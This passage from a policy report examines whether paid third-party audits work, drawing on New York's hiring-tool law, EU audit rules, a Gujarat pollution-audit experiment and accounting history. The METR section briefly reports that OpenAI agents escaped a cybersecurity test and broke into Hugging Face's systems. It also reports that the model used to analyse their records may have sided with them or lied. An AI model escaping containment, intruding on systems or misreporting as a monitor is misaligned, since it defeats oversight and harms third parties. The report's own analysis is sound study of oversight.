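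Real records had a different weakness, because employers that use the same tool may pool their data. An employer's posted audit may therefore contain little about its own applicants. If Larkfield pooled 50,000 applications from 20 customers, a customer that contributed 200 of them and chose its cut-off badly could post the pooled result, which its own rejected applicants would barely affect.

Auditors applied the formula differently because they disagreed over which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule is to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one that did. Some auditors also drew conclusions that their data did not justify. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit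 in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP told the city council that it was taking an "education-first approach" and had received few complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

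The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Complaints also depend on applicants knowing that a tool has scored them, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell them.

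The most revealing part of the review was a repeat of the department's own work. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.)

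Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and two reviewers might disagree because the rules are unclear. But DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, so carelessness probably explains much of the gap. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply.

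The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power, but the law's text supports the Comptroller on this point, since it lets city lawyers bring a case without waiting for a complaint. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but would not commit to looking for violators beyond complaints, researching why so few people complained, or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

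### What changed in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new research and analytics division, lists algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's early priorities, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

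The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring and management tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline reported on a council bill for an AI office that would run its own complaint portal and recommend enforcement. These steps may reveal more violations, but none changes which tools the audit law covers or sets a pass mark.

Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, and has required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An employer there can't comply just by publishing an audit that shows bias. But the law doesn't require an audit, so a rejected applicant may struggle to find out that the software was biased.

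### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem over who is covered. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission names each one publicly. If one of them published no audit report, the public could tell that it had broken the law.

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks the company against a long list of duties, which range from fairly concrete ones, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements, to broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections or to children. The auditor must not have sold the company other services connected with those duties during the previous year, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row.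 Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, which the companies published in late 2024.

The auditor gives a separate verdict on each duty, and one negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that failed one small duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that failed ten. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else. In the first round, auditors gave several platforms negative verdicts on particular duties, so they were at least able to report failures.

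The Commission's rules specify how auditors should plan an audit and how confident they should be in a verdict, but leave much of the standard for compliance to the company, which tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to judge itself. The auditor may criticise those benchmarks. Two auditors should still mostly agree about an advertising archive, because they can check whether a sample of advertisements appears in it. On the duty to address risks to children, one auditor might accept evidence that a platform held regular risk meetings, while another might want evidence that children saw less harmful material. Both could defend their verdicts under the Act, so readers can't safely use them to rank platforms. Bogen's complaint that the law is vague applies mainly to broad duties like this one.

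The first fine came from the Commission's own investigation, not from the audits. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers adequate access to data. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any auditor had reported. Unlike New York, which had little more than an audit rule, Europe also has a regulator with its own investigators.

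### Missing standards or bad drafting

People who want standards first can cite New York as a warning about audits that arrived too early. People who want audits now can reply that the city wrote and enforced its law badly. The findings support each side on different points:

| Finding | What it mainly points to |
|---|---|
| Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them | Drafting |
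| Employers could gain by hiding a low ratio | Drafting |
| Most test complaints never reached the department | Enforcement |
| The department found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17 | Enforcement, and perhaps unclear rules |
| An auditor used random scores as test data | Missing standards |
| More than half of audits reported ratios above 1 | An unclear standard |
| Auditors compared scores at the median instead of the employer's cut-off | A poor standard |
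| EU auditors judged broad risks with few agreed criteria | Missing standards |

Drafting and enforcement better explain why so few audits appeared. Even with a perfect method for measuring bias, employers could still have declared themselves exempt and posted no audit, and complaints could still have gone to the wrong office. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned during the rule-making that the definition of a covered tool was too narrow. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying had helped to shape that definition.

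Missing and poor standards better explain why the audits that did appear were so uninformative. This is a serious argument for setting standards first, because hiring has one of the oldest and simplest measures in the field, one percentage divided by another. If auditors can't agree on how to calculate that, they will probably disagree more about whether a model helps with biological weapons.

New York could have supplied much of what was missing without new science, in a few pages of rules that banned invented scores, required ratios at the employer's real cut-off and named the comparison group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend ten reforms, and several are equally practical. Employers would have to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and a public archive would stop them from overwriting old results. Other reforms, such as giving auditors deeper access to the software,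 would take more work.

New York's experience is stronger evidence against vague scope and passive enforcement than against requiring audits early. Europe's law defines its scope clearly but still gives auditors too few criteria. The Illinois law on frontier developers looks more like Europe's. It defines coverage by computing power and revenue, so companies have less room to exempt themselves than New York employers do, but auditors will have even less agreement on how to measure the risks.

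### Whether discrimination fell

No study of Local Law 144 shows that it reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced it, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, but found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from the first year. Auditors had also changed which data they used, so a better ratio might reflect different records instead of a fairer tool.

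Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in the city. This protects applicants from a biased tool, but the recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased than the tool, and the law does not require audits of them.

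The European audits have a similar gap. An auditor can find that a platform properly assessed a risk to children, but that finding does not show whether fewer children were harmed.

A city could design its next audit law to answer the question. The law could require employers to report selection rates for all applicants to the regulator, starting a year before audits became mandatory and including jobs where people do the screening. Researchers could then compare employers in the city with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the audits began. New York did not collect these figures before its law took effect, so even much better enforcement now could not provide a baseline.

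## Whether auditors paid by the audited company report honestly

One firm that audits hiring tools under New York City's law has never published an audit in which a tool failed. Its clients' tools may all have been good. But the clients chose the firm, paid it and could replace it the next year, which gives a firm reasons to avoid reporting bad news even if nobody asks it to.

Illinois bars developers from tying an audit fee to the result, so Larkfield could not pay $1 million for a clean report and nothing for a critical one. But it could still hire a different auditor the next year. If the auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from Larkfield and hopes to keep the work for ten years, a critical report puts up to $2 million at risk. Other developers would also notice which auditors were strict. The auditor could keep its clients happy without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, checking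 fewer records, or calling a serious failure a minor one.

Frontier developers are about to hire and pay their own auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to engage an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. It also leaves open, for example, whether a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then review them, according to Desai.

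Researchers can rarely measure how much such conflicts distort audits, because they seldom know what an honest auditor would have reported. They were able to find this out in one Indian state.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate.

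Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The study included all 473 plants of one class that were required to have audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the existing rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
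|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

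Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the two groups.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The pattern was clearest for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 73% of these readings as just under the limit (at least three-quarters of it), but re-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The low price of audits suggests how this happened. A proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly $800, so an auditor who charged $480 had probably not taken all the measurements.

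The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where they had been assigned at random and faced re-checks, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. But the new rules did not end false reporting. For boiler particles, auditors still reported 39% of readings as just under the limit, while re-checks found 14% in that range.

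Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed what plants did when a bad report was likely to bring penalties. Audits of AI developers may have less effect if a bad report has no consequences, and in Illinois a bad report is not in itself a violation.

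The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which part worked. They have weaker evidence on two parts, the accuracy bonuses and the re-checks. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently faced a re-check elsewhere. The experiment lasted only two years, and re-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not reduce that share.

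### What audits of AI would lack

The re-checks depended on a quantity that a second person could measure. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and the college measured 300 at the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later, the difference needed an explanation.

A second auditor can check some AI audit findings in a similar way, by recalculating Larkfield's impact ratio or looking again for the missing log of its March test. Scores on dangerous abilities are harder to re-check, even if Larkfield preserves the exact version of the model. If the first team reported that the model solved 3 of 40 laboratory problems and the second got it to solve 8, the first might have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. An opinion that Larkfield's danger threshold is adequate is a judgment, so a second auditor can't check it by measuring again.

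Detecting bias in audits also requires many comparable findings. Any single pollution reading can be off by chance, but the Gujarat researchers had 566 matched pairs of readings from plants under the old rules alone, so random errors largely cancelled out and the bias showed. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would produce too few comparable findings to reveal bias this way.

The market for AI audits is also very different from Gujarat's. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing a standard job at a predictable cost, and more of them volunteered for the scheme than it could use. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, who may need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business. They also note that a small number of well-known audit firms may have more reputation to protect,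 though American experience suggests that reputation alone is not enough to keep auditors honest.

These differences don't weaken the finding about the conflict of interest. If anything, an auditor whose judgement nobody can check has more room to please its client than one whose smoke measurements can be checked.

### Breast implants and company accounts

A paid inspector may find little when the company is deceiving it, as one European certifier's failure shows. Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device in the EU, it must hire a private certifier, known as a notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system for breast implants from 1997. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998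 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and nobody has shown that it knew about the silicone. Its fee may therefore not have been the main problem. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that the law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. A certifier that did more than the law required would have cost more than its rivals and annoyed its clients. The EU has since required certifiers of such manufacturers to make a surprise visit at least every five years and to test samples, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

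Audits of American companies' accounts suggest that auditors paid by the companies they audit can improve if somebody inspects their work. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine those auditors. It inspects a selection of audits every year at the largest audit firms, and at least every three years at the others. Companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but, as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not adopt the idea.

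Some governments kept the board's inspectors out of their countries, so researchers could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate their earnings less. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised trial like Gujarat's, but both suggest that inspections make audits more reliable.

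Inspection has not made auditors reliable. The board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Inspectors favour risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Inspections also lose most of their value when auditors know in advance which audits will be checked, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million over misconduct that included staff using leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect.

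Illinois's law on AI auditors has nothing like this board. California's designations and the proposed federal licences for IVOs would at least give an official some power over auditors, but that official would need staff to recheck the auditors' work.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Some of the OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 also broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation with unusual candor.

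Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The agents' records were far too long for three people to read, so the team used the credits to have AI agents do much of the analysis.

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes had worked. METR could describe the terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except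 where the report notes otherwise.

METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR took no fee, but it was still careful not to upset the company because it wanted to be let in again. Paying auditors from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would not have solved that problem, but a legal right of access might.

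The free credits raise a different concern because they paid for GPT-5.6 Sol. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that a model from the same family had taken part in the attack. METR estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It warns that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. With $400,000 of its own, METR could at least have run part of the analysis on another company's model.

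The arrangement also had strengths. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited METR's team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. The team started with about 285 records of agents' work and ended with about 1,300. OpenAI could have refused this further access, which would have made the published report much weaker.

METR depends on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, argues instead in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries. Apollo has a point, because donations would be unlikely to cover the audits if a law required them every year.

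Auditors funded by donors can also attract suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A developer could cite those ties to dismiss a critical report, whether or not the ties had influenced it.

### Comparing the remedies

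| Remedy | What the evidence shows | The difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Developers can stay out if the pool is voluntary |
| Assignment by a neutral body | Worked in the same package | Few qualified auditors to assign |
| Re-checks | Worked in the same package; inspections seem to have improved American company audits | Hard to repeat a judgement about adequacy |
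| Pay for accuracy | Reports became less favourable to plants when bonuses began | Needs a right answer to compare with |
| Rotation | A three-year limit did not stop false reports in Gujarat | Few replacements, and the client may choose them |
| Liability | A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent only in 2021 | Slow, and the FRONTIER Act would shield licensed auditors |

Rotating auditors looks weak as a safeguard when the company chooses the new auditor, who has the same reasons to be lenient as the old one. Rotation makes more sense when someone else chooses, because it can then stop the auditor from growing too close to the company.

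Penalties do little if nobody detects false reports. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates for false reports, but nobody was checking their readings. Liability also depends on detection, because a victim can't sue over a false audit that nobody has discovered. It can also be slow, as when the Paris appeal court ruled 11 years after inspectors exposed PIP. But liability could still compensate victims, which none of the other remedies does.

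Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh make the most complete proposal for AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They ask for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Developers would pay into it through an opt-in fee. Larkfield would no longer choose its auditor, and the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing it.

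The proposal therefore adopts two parts of the Gujarat package. Its main weakness is that the fee is optional. Plants in the experiment had to use the auditor they were assigned, but a developer with something to hide could decline to join the scheme and hire a more lenient auditor. Customers or insurers might come to distrust developers that stay out, but legislators wouldn't have to rely on that if they made the fee compulsory for any developer that must be audited.

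The clearinghouse would also need to re-check some audits. An assigned auditor with a fixed fee has less reason to lie, but also less reason to work hard, because a careless audit pays the same. The easiest findings to re-check are factual ones, such as whether a test took place, which version of the model the testers used and what score they recorded. Free credits should come under the same rules as fees. If the pool bought computing time, investigators would not have to ask the company they were investigating for it.

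### Whether government testers escape the problem

A government tester does not need Larkfield's business next year, so it lacks the simplest reason to be lenient. The PIP case also favours public inspectors, who found what a private certifier had missed for more than a decade. But public inspectors may not usually do this well. In Gujarat, the court ordered private audits after losing faith in public inspections.

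Testers who need a developer's consent can also face the pressure METR described. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could stop sharing models with it. Officials may have other reasons to be lenient with a company, such as hoping to work there or wanting their own country's industry to succeed.

Political pressure is a bigger risk for government auditors than for private ones. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one about the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, will make federal agencies less neutral, so they want private firms to do the audits. But the federal clearinghouse in their proposal could come under the same pressure when it assigns auditors. Choosing auditors by lottery from an accredited list would leave officials less room to reward or punish a company.

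Secrecy makes any bias harder to find, which is another reason to publish the federal review framework, as advocacy groups asked in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Some results may need to be classified, and outsiders couldn't re-check those the way engineering colleges re-checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. A second official body could re-check them instead. The EU could also draw reviewers from the 60 independent experts it appointed in June, whom Stan mentions.

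Government testers might do the most good by checking private auditors. AISI or CAISI could repeat a random fifth of the tests that auditors relied on, without telling the auditors which, and publish how often the results differed. This would take far fewer staff than auditing every developer, and private auditors would know that their work might be repeated by testers the client doesn't pay.

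## Whether standards come before legal duties or after them

Even an honest auditor needs standards to judge a company against. Supporters of immediate audits expect that a legal duty would lead to the missing standards being written, while those who want standards first expect early duties to end in poor checks or postponement. The EU postponed the start of its rules for high-risk AI because the standards were late.

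### What the EU expected standards to do

In EU product law, legislators set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, a method the European Commission traces to 1985. When the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard". A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that their products meet those requirements.

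The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems such as Larkfield's hiring tool. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A harmonised standard would set out how Larkfield should choose a level, measure it and record the result.

Standards are especially important because outsiders will check few of these systems. Providers of hiring, credit and education software do the conformity assessment themselves. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have followed harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the usual procedure for that product.

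### How the standards slipped

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, records two missed deadlines for the standards. The other dates show how the postponement followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk duties due to start on August 2, 2026 |
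| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law, and the first standard appears |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |

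One cause of the delay may be that the drafters began work while legislators were still changing the requirements. The Commission ordered the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act.

They also could not simply adopt an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated the following May that the standard did not fully match the Act. The committee therefore wrote a new one, in which "quality" means compliance with the Act's obligations.

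Someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that big technology companies dominated the standards committee and that the public could not see its membership or minutes. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but still asked it to get the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). None of this shows that companies slowed the work, but a company that wanted to put off its legal duties could have gained from a slow committee, and outsiders could not see who was delaying the work.

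### What the digital omnibus changed

The "Digital Omnibus on AI" is a set of amendments to the AI Act. In the Commission's original proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have applied six months after that confirmation for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI inside regulated products. The duties would have applied from fixed final dates even if no standards or guidance were ready.

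That arrangement would have rewarded delay. If the Commission had confirmed on January 1, 2027, that the standards were ready, Larkfield's duties would have begun on July 1. If the committee had not finished the standards until the summer, the duties would have begun on the final date of December 2, giving Larkfield five more months.

Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the amendments on June 16, 2026 and the member states' governments on June 29, according to the Council of the European Union. The final text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline:

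| Type of high-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation cites both late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have removed every reason for delay.

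The postponement will also exempt more systems from the rules. A system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If Larkfield first sells its hiring tool in Europe in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, so many of these exemptions may be short.

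By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one AI standard, and the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect by saying, "This standard changes everything." An assessor could use EN 18286 to check whether Larkfield has a proper procedure for testing its hiring tool, but would need other standards to judge the tool's accuracy or its handling of data.

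### Missing standards or a movable deadline

Supporters of the postponement argue that companies can't sensibly comply with a rule nobody has explained. Without a standard, Larkfield might pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and French and German regulators might then disagree with the guess and with each other. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards before the duties began. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks welcomed the delay.

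This is a good argument about cost, particularly for small companies, but the duties could legally have started without the standards because companies have always been free to show compliance in other ways. The regulation mentions higher costs and a heavier burden, but does not say that compliance was impossible.

The opposing argument is that the standards bodies worked fastest when the deadline was close, and that legislators then removed the pressure by postponing it. The October 2025 measures let the committees publish a draft directly after a favourable public vote, according to the Longterm Wiki. The Commission proposed the postponement a month later.

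The dates only partly support this argument. The standards bodies missed their first two deadlines while the Act's start date was still firm, and even under their emergency plan, the standards would have arrived months after August 2026. The start date also put pressure on the wrong people, because AI companies and their customers would have borne the burden of starting without standards, while the standards bodies faced no penalty for being late.

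A stronger criticism is that the Commission did not have its fallback ready. If the standards bodies miss a deadline, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as standards do. The amending regulation lists these specifications among the things that were late. A simple interim specification in early 2026 might have let at least some of the duties start on time.

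Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement for a different reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing this. If she is right, finished standards will clarify the requirements without reducing them.

### A code of practice in place of standards

By contrast, the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, before any harmonised standards existed. By October 2026 the Commission had still not asked for any. Developers can instead rely on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

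The Act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. The drafters published it on July 10, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began, and legislators did not change the start date. If the code had failed, the Commission could have issued common rules. This case is the clearest European evidence that a fixed date helps, though a code is easier to finish than a harmonised standard because its drafters do not have to go through the standards bodies' full procedure.

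The code's safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so Larkfield's large model would qualify. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as testing it itself. There are two exceptions:

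- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

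The second exception closely resembles a proposal in Soder and Oueslati's *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), made before the code was final. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no assessor. They expected the requirement to give new evaluation organisations the certainty to enter the market, as supporters of the Illinois law also predict. The exception deals with the shortage of auditors without suspending the duty for everyone, but it could become a loophole if developers advertise for evaluators on terms that no good one would accept.

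The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it enforces the Act rather than the code, and the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them without specifying that outsiders must take part. A company that refused to sign the code, as Meta did, may try to use its own tests to show that it complies with the Act.

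The code also gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. It still needs explaining too, as with its commitment that developers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks. In October 2026, more than a year after the duties began, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret that commitment and offered a detailed checklist.

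Much of the guidance is therefore arriving after the duty has taken effect for companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by November. It is too early to know whether the code has led to better evaluations or more qualified evaluators.

### American company audits before 1939

Supporters of immediate audits often cite American accounting, where the legal duty came before the standards. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to supply accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require certified annual accounts from listed companies.

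Many large companies already hired auditors, and the Federal Reserve had published guidance on auditing a balance sheet in 1917. But auditors had no formal, binding statement of what they had to do. They commonly relied on a company's records of its inventory without physically checking that it existed.

McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, took advantage of that habit. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented a trade in drugs supposedly stored in Canadian warehouses. When the fraud came to light in December 1938, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets turned out to be fictitious. Price Waterhouse had audited the accounts for years by checking the paperwork, which was consistent because the swindlers had forged it carefully.

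In 1939, the American Institute of Accountants issued its first Statement on Auditing Procedure. It required auditors to be present when a company counted its inventory, where practicable, and to confirm with customers that they owed what the company claimed. Neither procedure needed new science, but it took a scandal for the profession to make them a formal duty, six years after the law began requiring audits.

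General standards took longer still. From 1941, the SEC required auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession did not formally adopt a set of them until 1948. NetChoice's complaint that Illinois relies on standards that do not exist would also have applied to American company audits during those seven years.

This history supports the claim that useful standards can follow a legal duty, but gives less support to the claim that they follow quickly. If the equivalent statement for AI auditing took as long as the first accounting statement did, it would arrive in 2034, six years after audits begin in Illinois. The 1933 Act also let investors sue accountants over misleading certified accounts, which gave auditors a reason to want clear rules. The Illinois Act has no such provision for AI auditors.

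### Boilers, where most states had a standard first

Steam boilers show how a standard can come first. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts killed 58 people. Two years later Massachusetts adopted legal rules for building boilers, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then might have to make different boilers for different states.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 and published a national boiler code in 1915. Other states and cities could then write that code into law instead of inventing their own. Their inspectors had an agreed specification from the first day, including formulas for steel thickness, which spared them the problem American auditors had in the 1930s.

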